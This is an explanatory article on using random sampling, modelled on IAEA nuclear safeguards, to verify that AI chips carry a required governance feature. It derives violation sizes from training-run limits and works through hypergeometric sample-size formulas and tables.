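# Sampling AI chips to check for a required governance feature: methods from nuclear safeguards and inspection games

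## How nuclear inspectors use sampling, and why AI chips might need it

Sampling inspection means checking a claim about many objects by testing a random few of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, relies on it because its inspectors cannot measure every drum and cylinder in every plant. Some researchers have proposed the same method for AI accelerators, the specialised chips for training and running large AI models. They envisage a future agreement requiring every accelerator to carry a governance feature, meaning hardware or firmware that lets outsiders check or limit what the chip does.

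Suppose such an agreement exists, and a producer declares that all 1,000,000 accelerators it made this year comply. The inspector has no reason to take this on trust and no means of testing a million chips. The test that Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose includes imaging the chip in great detail and provoking it to see whether it disables itself when someone tampers with it. That is slow work, and it may ruin the chip. So the inspector tests some chips and has to reach a judgement about the rest. Suppose also that 10,000 altered chips, one in a hundred, would be a serious violation, and that the inspector wants a 90% chance of finding at least one. An altered chip is one that the producer declares compliant although its feature is missing, disabled or secretly changed. (All these numbers are hypothetical, and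 choosing the 10,000 is a problem in its own right.)

### How the IAEA checks a declared inventory

States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and plant operators list how much each item holds. Inspectors sort the items into strata, which are groups similar enough in size and composition to share one sampling rule, and draw a random sample from each. They measure the sampled items and compare each result with the operator's figure for that item. As the IAEA (1982) noted in its statistical manual, comparing item by item removes a source of error, because real variation in how much each cylinder holds does not affect the difference between its measured and recorded amounts.

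Some gap between measured and declared content is normal, since every instrument has some error. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes a procedure in which inspectors treat an item as defective when its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared content. The standard deviation is the typical spread of the instrument's errors. For incoming shipments, where an operator might understate what arrived, inspectors instead check whether the measured content is more than three standard deviations above the declared content. A gap beyond the threshold is an alarm, and the next step, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, is to investigate its cause.

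The IAEA's target for the plan is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The amount is larger for material that needs more processing. For an enrichment plant, Bevill and colleagues use 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for the enriched product and 10,000 kilograms for natural uranium.

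The measure of a plan is its detection probability, which is the chance that inspectors identify at least one defective item if someone has diverted one significant quantity. Assuming a diversion does not mean the IAEA suspects one. The IAEA wants a would-be diverter to know the odds in advance, and its stated objective includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned diversions but never carried them out. Over the same period, the safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. This record is consistent with the view that inspection deters cheating with declared material, but does not prove it,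 because some states may never have wanted to cheat and others could use undeclared facilities instead. Sampling only checks declared items, so sampling AI chips would likewise miss a secret chip factory.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

A diverter has to decide how much nuclear material to take from each item and how many items to take it from. The crudest scheme is to take all or most of the material from a few items, which is called a gross defect. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models this as emptying as few items as possible. In a partial defect, the diverter takes a sizeable share of an item's material. In a bias defect, the diverter takes a small amount from each of many items, hoping the shortfall will pass for measurement error.

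According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, inspectors look for partial defects by weighing items or measuring their radiation, with an uncertainty of roughly 1 to 10%. Finding bias defects requires taking samples of the material and analyzing them in a laboratory, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1%.

An example from Bevill and colleagues makes the differences concrete. The plant is invented, but they call its figures representative of real calculations. One stratum consists of 500 cylinders, each holding 60 kilograms of uranium-235 on paper, and inspectors have three methods, with standard deviations of 15%, 2% and 0.1%. Simple arithmetic on those inputs gives three ways of removing 75 kilograms:

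| Defect | Cylinders raided | Missing from each | Methods that would flag a raided cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 2 | 37.5 kg (62.5%) | All three, almost always |
| Partial | 5 | 15 kg (25%) | The 2% and 0.1% methods; the 15% method seldom |
| Bias | 500 | 0.15 kg (0.25%) | Only the 0.1% method, about three times in ten |

Spreading the theft over more cylinders makes each loss harder to measure but more likely to be sampled. The inspectors in the example measure 44 of the 500 cylinders across all methods, so if the diverter raids only two, there is about a 17% chance that at least one is in the sample. If the diverter skims all 500, every sampled cylinder is short. The best instrument would detect the loss in any one of them only 30% of the time, but the inspectors use it on seven cylinders, which gives about a 92% chance of at least one alarm if its errors are independent. The diverter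 in this plant therefore does much better with a few large thefts. Inspectors calculate the detection probability across the whole range, from a few large defects to many small ones, and report the lowest, so they don't have to guess which scheme a diverter would prefer.

Inspectors therefore use two kinds of sampling. In attributes sampling, they check each selected item for a yes-or-no property, such as whether the material is there. In variables sampling, they measure items on a scale and test the combined differences from what the operator declared, which can reveal shortfalls too small to notice in any single item.

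Chips have rough counterparts to all three defects. A chip with no governance feature resembles an emptied cylinder, and one whose feature switches off in certain operating modes resembles a partly emptied cylinder. A usage meter that undercounts slightly on every chip would resemble a bias defect. These undercounts add up, as missing uranium does. An undercount of 1% across a million equally busy chips hides as much computation as 10,000 chips with no meter. A feature that acts as a lock either holds or does not, so inspectors would naturally ask whether each chip's lock works instead of adding up amounts.

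### Why an average defect rate is the wrong target

Chip factories already test their products heavily, but ordinary tests are meant to help manufacturers that want to find their own mistakes. As Aarne and Petrie point out, these tests look for manufacturing flaws and check that the design works as expected.

In that setting, defects arise by accident, such as when a machine drifts out of adjustment or dust gets onto a batch of wafers. Past output is therefore a fair guide to future output, and it makes sense to estimate the average defect rate. A buyer may accept a rate of 1% and ask only for evidence that the factory stays below it.

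An inspector checking for a governance feature is looking for defects that someone introduced deliberately. The producer can decide how many chips to alter, which ones, when and how, after studying the inspection plan. In the hypothetical example, altering 1% of the chips is already a serious violation. The producer could also send all 10,000 altered chips to one data centre, where every chip would then be free of control, even though the rate across the year's output was still 1%. Five years without altered chips would be little evidence about the sixth if the producer had planned to wait until then.

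The inspector therefore asks whether the inspection would probably have found an altered chip if the producer had altered 10,000 of them. An estimate of the average defect rate can be a poor guide to the answer. If 10,000 of the million chips were altered, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37% of the time, even with a perfect test. The inspector would then estimate a defect rate of zero, which might satisfy a quality engineer.

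### What a governance feature is, and where it could go missing

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by what they do (monitor use, verify claims about it, or enforce limits) and by how ready they are. One of the more ambitious is a meter on the chip that counts the calculations it performs. Ansari describes three ways to build it:

- Engineers could scatter thousands of tiny security blocks through the chip, each of which runs down a usage allowance. Ten thousand such blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an H100, an Nvidia accelerator.
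- They could put a separate "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. This is the design that Aarne and Petrie have in mind.
- They could adapt the performance counters that an H100 already contains. Ansari rates this cheapest option the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can reach the counters and their makers intended them for debugging.

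Where a producer could cheat would depend on which of these an agreement chose. At the design stage, someone could write a subtle weakness into the plans. Every chip would then carry the weakness and still match the approved design, so comparing sampled chips with the design would not reveal it. The remedy is to review the design itself, and Aarne and Petrie suggest a review in which mistrustful countries justify each choice to one another. During fabrication, when the factory prints circuits onto silicon wafers, it could use a different pattern for some wafers that leaves out or disables the security blocks. In packaging, when workers mount and enclose the finished silicon, the producer could omit the guarantee processor or fit an enclosure that does not respond to tampering. Firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, comes last and is the easiest to change afterwards, so checking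 it on a new chip shows only what the chip was running at the time of the inspection.

None of this hardware is ready for a treaty. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved, and warn that a flaw found late could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Sampling can show that the agreed feature is present on the chips, but no number of samples can show whether the feature would withstand a state determined to defeat it.

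### Who has proposed sampling chips, and how far any agreement has got

Baker credits Shavit with a sampling scheme for data centres, in which inspectors name a random set of chip serial numbers that a facility claims to hold and the operator has to produce those chips. Baker then sketched a hypothetical treaty that would oblige states to ensure that advanced AI chips keep certain required features. Inspectors would check a random sample for tampering, both soon after production and at data centres and storage sites. He offered the sketch as evidence that methods from nuclear arms control could verify compliance, and stated that it was not a policy recommendation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected chips from the factory match the intended design.

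Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand, alongside continuous oversight of the production line. They calculate that sampling at this rate would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. (Their footnote describes the formula as the chance that no compromised device enters the sample, but it gives the chance that at least one does.) The 63% figure also assumes that the test identifies every compromised device in the sample, which would be difficult when the changes are hidden in a modern chip.

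No international agreement provides for such checks on AI chips. In April 2026 Ansari placed international proposals for governing AI computation at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip production from fabrication through testing and packaging to assembly, in order to track every new chip until it reaches a declared data centre. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex and contains no rule for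 sampling chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A more modest proposal would work through American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, pick serial numbers at random and require owners to send in those chips. Officials would check the identifiers against export records and return the chips. Owners already deal with some turnover, as in one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators where operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware faults. The recall would show that an exported chip still exists and that its owner can produce it. It would not test for a governance feature, but an agency that already had randomly chosen chips in hand could readily add such a test.

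## Deciding how many altered chips would matter

If 10,000 chips in a million are altered, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of including none of them. That chance rises to about 90% if 1,000 are altered and falls to almost zero if 100,000 are. The same 100 tests can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on how many altered chips would matter. The inspector has to choose that number, the violation size, before calculating how many chips to test.

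IAEA inspectors can look up the significant quantity. Chips have no agreed equivalent, and choosing one is partly a political decision. The parties to an agreement have to say what they want to prevent, and engineers can then estimate how many chips someone would need to do it. The estimate is easiest for a large training run, because the main input is the amount of computation, which is known.

### From a training run to a number of chips

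Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of an owner's AI chips for traces of training runs above an agreed size. To find the smallest number of chips that could carry out such a run, Shavit divides the total computation by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per day × days)

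Suppose the agreement prohibits training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, gives about that figure for xAI's model Grok 4 and lists it as the largest known run. Developers may have done larger runs since, as Epoch estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Shavit's figure for an H100 chip is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, the run would take about 5.8 million chip-days, which 58,000 H100s could supply in 100 days.

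This assumes that every chip works at full speed throughout. In practice, chips spend some time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of full speed, an illustrative figure, the producer would need about 145,000 chips.

Assuming full speed is the cautious choice for the inspector because it gives a smaller violation size, and detecting a smaller number of altered chips takes more tests. An inspector who plans for 58,000 altered chips when the producer needs 145,000 runs more tests than necessary. Planning for 145,000 when the producer needs only 58,000 is worse, because a plan with a 90% chance of detecting a violation of 145,000 chips has only about a 60% chance of detecting one of 58,000.

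The number of chips a producer needs depends as much on the length of the run as on the speed of each chip. A producer willing to wait a year instead of 100 days would need about 16,000 H100s. In Shavit's scheme, waiting longer gains the producer almost nothing, because inspectors keep returning to the data centre and a longer run gives them more chances to pick each chip. An inspector who samples chips only once, as they leave the factory, doesn't get those extra chances. The assumed length of the run then directly changes how many altered chips would matter, and a cautious inspector would assume a long run.

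Chips have also improved since the H100. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* they had the computing power of 2 million H100s. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the 100-day run would need about 23,000 chips and the year-long run about 6,300. If better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with half the operations, an agreement meant to prevent that model would have to halve its limit, which would also halve the violation size.

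At full speed, 10,000 of these newer chips could complete the run in about 230 days. The 10,000 in the hypothetical example is therefore a reasonable violation size for an agreement that prohibits runs of this size and takes into account that a producer might be willing to wait that long.

### Which training runs to prohibit

The largest uncertainty is in the limit itself. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found four that set a strict limit on the total operations in a training run. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow ten times as much, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre, in separate proposals, would each allow a thousand times as much. Shavit's formula turns these limits into numbers of H100s for a 100-day run:

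| Limit (operations) | Proposed by | Chips at full speed | Chips at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 116 | 289 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1,160 | 2,890 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 116,000 | 289,000 |

Refining the engineering assumptions would not make a difference anywhere near a factor of a thousand. At the MIRI limit, sampling may not be practical. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, the rate that Aarne and Petrie suggest, they would have about an 11% chance of picking any of 116 altered chips.

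Miotti and colleagues would also limit how fast a group of chips may compute, to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁰. Using Shavit's figure for the speed of an H100, those limits correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 chips. A speed limit is simpler to convert into a violation size because it doesn't require guessing how long the producer would let a run continue.

Technical knowledge can narrow the choice of limit but not settle it. Shavit argues that limits should depend on what the resulting models could do, but says researchers cannot yet reliably predict this from the amount of computation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A much lower threshold might mean intruding on consumer hardware, and small violations could fall within the margin of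 error. A much higher one might miss models near the frontier that threaten national security. They still think it may be practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips, since the largest developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025.

### Why other figures near 10,000 are not substitutes

Two other published figures are close to the example's 10,000 and could easily be borrowed without a derivation. Baker assumed in 2023 that a violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. He only needed a plausible range, because he was roughly estimating whether inspections would cost more than nuclear ones. He compared this with PaLM, a Google language model trained on about 6,000 chips over two months. At the speed Shavit gives for the H100, Baker's range corresponds to between 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ operations, so its lower end is now below the largest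 known training run.

The other figure comes from satellite surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Data centres of that size usually have large cooling plants, which look out of place on a small building. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or supermarket's. The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single analysis, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if someone deliberately conceals them.

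The satellite figure is a limit on what an outsider can see, not a measure of how much computing power is dangerous. If 1,000 chips were enough for a prohibited run, they would be dangerous even though satellites could not detect them. Satellites also would not help if the altered chips stayed in a declared data centre, because the building would look the same from above whether or not their governance features worked. Epoch estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so the 58,000 needed for the 100-day run would be about a twelfth of its capacity.

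Satellite coverage can still affect how much the inspector relies on sampling. If altered chips would be useful only at a secret site, satellites provide some protection against large groups of them, and the sampling plan matters most for smaller groups. If the chips could be misused in a declared data centre, sampling has to cover large groups too.

### Choosing the population

The difficulty of finding a violation depends on both the number of altered chips and the population they are hidden in. In the hypothetical example, the population is one producer's output for a year. A million accelerators is realistic for a large producer. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and closely related H200s in 2024.

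A narrower choice would be a single chip model. Testing would be simpler because all the chips would have the same design, but the producer could spread its alterations over several models. If each model had its own violation size of 10,000, a producer with five models could alter almost 50,000 chips while staying just below 10,000 for each model.

The world stock is the other extreme, at 20.2 million frontier AI chips according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who used Epoch AI's data. Ten thousand altered chips would be 1% of the producer's annual output but only 0.05% of the world stock, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including one. The share also shrinks as the stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a fixed amount of prohibited computing power became three times harder to find by random sampling.

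Finding the chips to sample would be difficult as well. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner, but knowing a chip's owner does not always reveal its location. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. An agreement would need owners to declare the chips missing from these records, whereas a factory already has a list of the chips it made.

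Mixed populations raise a further problem because chips differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rates of low-precision operations. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, while the older, cheaper TPU v5e counts as about 0.2, so the same number of altered chips could represent more than eleven times as much computing power. It would make more sense for the agreement to state the violation size in computing power and let inspectors convert it into a number of chips for each model. The conversion is imperfect, since Epoch relies on specifications and real performance can differ, but counting all chips equally would be much worse.

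Chips outside the population matter too. Shavit points out that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features his scheme requires, and that governments might be unable to locate or upgrade them. Someone who needs 10,000 uncontrolled chips and already has 4,000 old ones needs only 6,000 altered ones. The violation size should therefore be the number of chips needed for the prohibited activity, minus the number that the producer or its customer could plausibly obtain elsewhere.

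### Small violations that add up

A producer might try to accumulate altered chips by altering fewer than 10,000 each year. Suppose that each year's sample has a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip if the producer has altered 10,000, and that the test never misses. A producer that alters 2,000 a year then has about a 63% chance of escaping detection in any one year, but only a 10% chance of escaping for all five years it needs to reach 10,000. Inspectors therefore have the same 90% chance of catching it as if it had altered all the chips in one year.

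Spreading the violation over several years therefore doesn't in itself defeat random sampling, but it does when the rules treat each year separately. If the agreement tolerated fewer than 10,000 altered chips a year, inspectors might find one in the second year and have no grounds to act on it. Spreading the violation also works if inspectors skip some years or cut their sample after a few clean results.

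A state could also spread the altered chips across several firms. Suppose ten firms each make a million chips and alter 1,000 of them. If inspectors sample all ten firms at the rate just described, they again have about a 90% chance of finding an altered chip somewhere. If they inspect only one firm, the chance is about 21%. Shavit raises the same problem for a government that forces several companies to contribute chips to one training run. He proposes monitoring all of them as if they were a single large owner, which takes many more samples and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

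Cumulative accounting extends that idea over time. The inspector keeps one record for all the firms under a state's control, showing how many chips they made each year, how many of those have been tested, and how many are still in service. Each year the inspector calculates the chance that all the inspections so far would have found an altered chip if 10,000 of the chips now in service were altered. This shows whether too few chips from any year have been tested, in which case inspectors could test more of them. The record should also account for how long chips have been running, because 2,000 chips used for five years can do as many operations as 10,000 used for one.

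Altered chips may be only part of a violation. A state could alter 5,000 declared chips and secretly make another 5,000, keeping each scheme below the number that inspectors are trying to detect. Baker proposes setting a lower threshold for each part of the verification system than for the whole, so that the tolerated amounts do not add up to a serious violation. If 10,000 uncontrolled chips would be a serious violation, the sampling plan would then have to be able to detect a smaller number of altered chips.

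### How far the comparison with the significant quantity holds

The IAEA's significant quantity is also a convention, and a skilled bomb designer might manage with less. But it has a physical basis. Below a certain mass, which depends on the material and the design, a nuclear chain reaction dies out, so too little material cannot make even a weaker bomb.

Computing power has no such minimum. A producer with 5,000 altered chips instead of 10,000 can take twice as long over the same training run, or train a model with half the computation. This makes any exact threshold somewhat arbitrary, but also makes small errors in it less serious. Shavit cites research suggesting that a model's error falls only slowly as computation increases, and infers that failing to detect a run less than twice the permitted size may have limited consequences. This suggests that the choice between 8,000 and 10,000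 chips matters little, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the treaty proposals, whose thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

Altered chips can also be reused, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. The same 10,000 accelerators could train one prohibited model this year and another the next. A violation size based on a single training run therefore understates what a successful cheat would gain, especially if the chips stayed in service for several years.

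The number of chips needed for a dangerous model will probably change, unlike the physics of plutonium. An agreement would need a procedure for lowering the violation size, and each reduction would weaken the evidence from earlier inspections. A sample that had a 90% chance of detecting a violation of 10,000 altered chips had only about a 68% chance of detecting one of 5,000. If the parties later decided that 5,000 was enough to matter, inspectors would have to find the older chips in data centres and test more of them.

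## Calculating the sample when the test is reliable

Once inspectors have fixed the violation size, they can calculate how many chips to test. The calculation is simplest if the test flags every altered chip and passes every sound one. Real tests miss some alterations, so the sample sizes that follow are minimums. They also assume that inspectors draw chips individually and at random from the whole population, in which case it doesn't matter whether the altered chips are scattered or concentrated in a few production lots.

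### The chance of missing every altered chip

In the hypothetical example, 990,000 of the million chips are sound, so the first chip drawn has a 99% chance of being sound. If it is, 989,999 sound chips remain among 999,999, and the chance for the second chip is very slightly lower. Multiplying the two fractions gives the chance that both are sound, and each further chip adds a fraction to the product. For a population of N chips of which d are altered, the chance that a sample of n chips misses every altered one is

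(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The sample size comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of drawing a certain number of items of one kind from a finite population without putting any back. In the example, the chance of finding no altered chips is 10.01% after 229 tests and 9.91% after 230. The inspector wants a 90% chance of finding at least one, so needs to test 230 chips.

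Finding a single altered chip counts as a detection here. The IAEA calls this a zero-acceptance plan in its statistical manual (1982), because inspectors accept the declaration only if the sample contains no defects, and uses it to keep the number of inspections down. If inspectors acted only after finding a second altered chip, they would need more tests, about 390, for the same 90% chance of detection.

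### Two shortcuts and why both are safe

The exact expression cannot be solved directly for n, so a computer has to try one sample size after another. Two approximations avoid this search.

For the first, imagine that the inspector puts each chip back after testing it. Every draw then has the same chance, 1 − d/N, of producing a sound chip, and the chance of n sound chips in a row is (1 − d/N)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the detection probability the inspector wants, and taking natural logarithms gives

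n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − d/N)

The second is the IAEA's, and it looks at the matter from the side of the altered chips. If inspectors test n chips out of N, any particular altered chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. Treating the d altered chips as if each escaped independently of the others, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting that equal to 1 − p gives

n = N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/d))

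Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, write the same relation as 1 − n/N = (1 − p)^(1/d). This form is perhaps easier to remember, since the fraction left untested is the d-th root of the miss chance the inspector will tolerate. In the hypothetical example, the first formula gives 229.1 and the second 230.2. Inspectors always round up, so the sample sizes are 230 and 231.

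Both formulas overestimate the chance of missing every altered chip, so neither can give too small a sample. The inspector tests slightly more chips than necessary. One formula assumes that the inspector puts each chip back after testing it and so may test the same chip twice. Keeping tested chips out avoids these repeats, and each sound chip removed slightly raises the proportion of altered chips among the rest. The IAEA's formula overestimates the chance for a similar reason. If one altered chip has escaped the sample, the n sampled chips all came from the other N − 1, so the next altered chip was slightly more likely to be among them.

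The with-replacement formula is accurate when the sample is a small part of the population, and the IAEA's formula is accurate when the altered chips are a small part of it. If 10 chips in the million were altered, the with-replacement formula would give a sample of 230,258, when about 205,700 tests are enough. The IAEA formula's sample sizes stay close even when altered chips are common, but the manual warns against using it in reverse in that case, to calculate the chance that a given sample misses them all. If half of the million chips were altered, four tests would miss them all about 6% of the time, but the IAEA's formula would give 13.5%. Neither formula ever gives too small a sample, so an inspector can calculate both and use the smaller answer.

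The manual also gives a closer approximation, which replaces N in the IAEA's formula with N − (d − 1)/2. For the example this yields 229.1, which rounds up to the exact answer of 230. The usual formula does little harm because the correction reduces the sample by at most about 1.2 chips at a 90% detection probability, 1.5 at 95% and 2.3 at 99%, however large the population. When the IAEA was reviewing its statistical methods, Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* similarly found that, in every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample was either the same size as the IAEA's or smaller by one, two or three items. They thought the exact calculation worth having where samples are expensive. Testing an AI chip may well be expensive, particularly if the test destroys it, but in this example the exact calculation saves only one chip in 231.

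The calculated sample can be too small when the assumed number of defective items is not a whole number. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, considers a store of 78 items in which 3% are defective. That makes 2.34 defective items, which is impossible, yet most software will accept the number and return a sample of 56. Treating the store as a mixture of cases, some with two defective items and some with three, gives 58. In 2022, under the same title, Wendelberger warned that the approximations auditors use can come out too small as well as too large. Fractions could arise with chips when inspectors convert a violation size in computing power into a number of chips. The fraction is irrelevant with thousands of altered chips but matters with two or three, and rounding the violation size down is the safe choice.

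### Why the altered share drives the answer

The IAEA's formula gives these sample sizes for a population of a million chips. At a 90% detection probability, the exact sample size is one chip smaller in each row.

| Altered chips | Share of population | Tests for 50% | Tests for 90% | Tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 70 | 231 | 461 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 693 | 2,300 | 4,595 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 6,908 | 22,763 | 45,008 |
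| 10 | 0.001% | 66,968 | 205,672 | 369,043 |

For most of the table, the number of tests needed for a 90% chance of detection is about 2.3 divided by the share of chips that are altered. (The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. For a 50% chance the figure is 0.7, and for 99% it is 4.6.) If a tenth as many chips are altered, the same chance of detection therefore takes ten times as many tests. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% only doubles the sample. In the first row, for example, each further batch of about 230 tests cuts the chance of a miss to a tenth of what it was.

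Once a population is large, its size hardly affects the number of tests needed. For its most sensitive category of nuclear material, the US Department of Energy requires 95% confidence of finding a defect if 3% of the items are defective. According to Wendelberger's tables for the department, that takes 63 tests in a store of 100 items, 94 in a store of 1,000, and 99 in a store of either 15,000 or ten million. In a small store, each test noticeably reduces the number of remaining items that could be defective. In a large one it doesn't, so only the proportion of defective items matters.

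The violation size, however, is a number of chips rather than a proportion, so the sample has to grow with the population. Two worked examples in the IAEA's manual, both for a 95% detection probability, show the same effect with nuclear material. In the first, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium in each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. A diverter would have to empty 75 containers, or 0.6% of them, and the sample is 470. In the second, a store holds 360 containers of powder with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium in each. Taking 8 kilograms means emptying about 21 containers, or nearly 6%, and the sample is 48. The sample is roughly ten times smaller than in the first example because the share of containers emptied is roughly ten times larger.

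The rule of thumb becomes inaccurate towards the bottom of the table, where the sample is a sizeable part of the population. If only one chip is altered, the chance of finding it equals the fraction of chips tested, so a 90% chance takes 900,000 tests. Two altered chips would take 683,773 tests and five would take 369,043. Random sampling can't avoid this, because it relies on there being many altered chips, any one of which is enough to find. When there are only a handful, the inspector has to test a large part of the output. If the test ruined the chips, looking for ten altered ones would destroy a fifth of a year's production.

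An inspector who can run a few thousand tests on chips from a producer of this size can therefore look only for violations of about 1,000 chips or more. If the parties believe that 100 altered chips would be dangerous, they need a test cheap enough to run on tens of thousands of chips, or some other way of overseeing production.

### When chips differ in performance

All of these formulas count items, so they treat every altered chip as equally serious. The IAEA simplifies in the same way by assuming that every item in a stratum holds the average amount of nuclear material. Jaech and Donoho (1989) pointed out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this assumption is generally untrue to some extent. They worked out adjusted sample sizes, first for strata whose item weights cluster around a few values and then for strata whose weights vary more generally.

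A diverter who wants to empty as few items as possible will start with the fullest. The number they must empty depends on how the contents happen to vary, so the required sample size is uncertain. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* therefore evaluates the expected sample size as a measure of cost and the expected chance of selecting a falsified item as a measure of effectiveness.

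The same reasoning applies to chips, where the differences can be far larger. If half of the million chips are the recent TPU, equal to 2.3 H100s, and half are the older one, equal to 0.2, the average chip is equal to 1.25 H100s. If the agreement sets the violation size at the computing power of 12,500 H100s, an inspector who divides this by the average gets 10,000 chips and tests 231. But a producer that alters only the recent model needs 5,435 chips, and a random sample of 231 has about a 72% chance of including at least one of them.

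The inspector could plan for the worst case and assume that every altered chip is of the more powerful kind, but that raises the sample to 424. Sampling the two models separately takes fewer tests. For a 90% chance of detecting a violation confined to either model, the inspector needs to test 212 of the recent chips and 19 of the older ones. The older model needs so few tests because a producer relying on it would have to alter 62,500 chips, an eighth of all the older chips it made. The total is 231, the same as before, but most of the tests are on the more powerful chips.

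Chips of one model share a specification, so they should differ much less in performance than containers of nuclear material differ in content. Putting each model in its own stratum therefore removes most of the problem for chips. The problem would return if a producer sold faster and slower versions of the same model and inspectors put them all in one stratum.

### Two early estimates for AI chips

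Two papers from 2023 give sample sizes for AI chips. They are now mainly of historical interest because both cover chips in use rather than a factory's output, and the world's stock of chips has changed a lot since then.

The traces of training that Shavit wanted inspectors to look for are fingerprints of the model in a chip's memory, which the chip's firmware would save at random moments. With d for the number of chips that the run needs, C for the number the owner holds, f for the average number of fingerprints saved per day, T for the length of the run in days and Tₘ for the days between rounds of inspection, the number of chips to inspect in each round is

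s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (d/C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))) × Tₘ/T

This is the with-replacement formula with two additions. The term 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ) is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one fingerprint between inspections. At one fingerprint every ten days and one inspection a month, it is about 95%. The factor Tₘ/T reduces the sample in each round because a long run spans several rounds, any of which could detect it.

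Shavit assumes that the run uses every chip at full speed, that inspectors know of all the owner's chips, and that a single fingerprint is enough to prove a violation. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size. A fingerprint from before the run reached the limit isn't evidence of a violation, since the owner might have stopped there, so the run has to continue well past the limit before there is much evidence for inspectors to find.

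Some of the results, for a 90% chance of detecting a 30-day run on H100s:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
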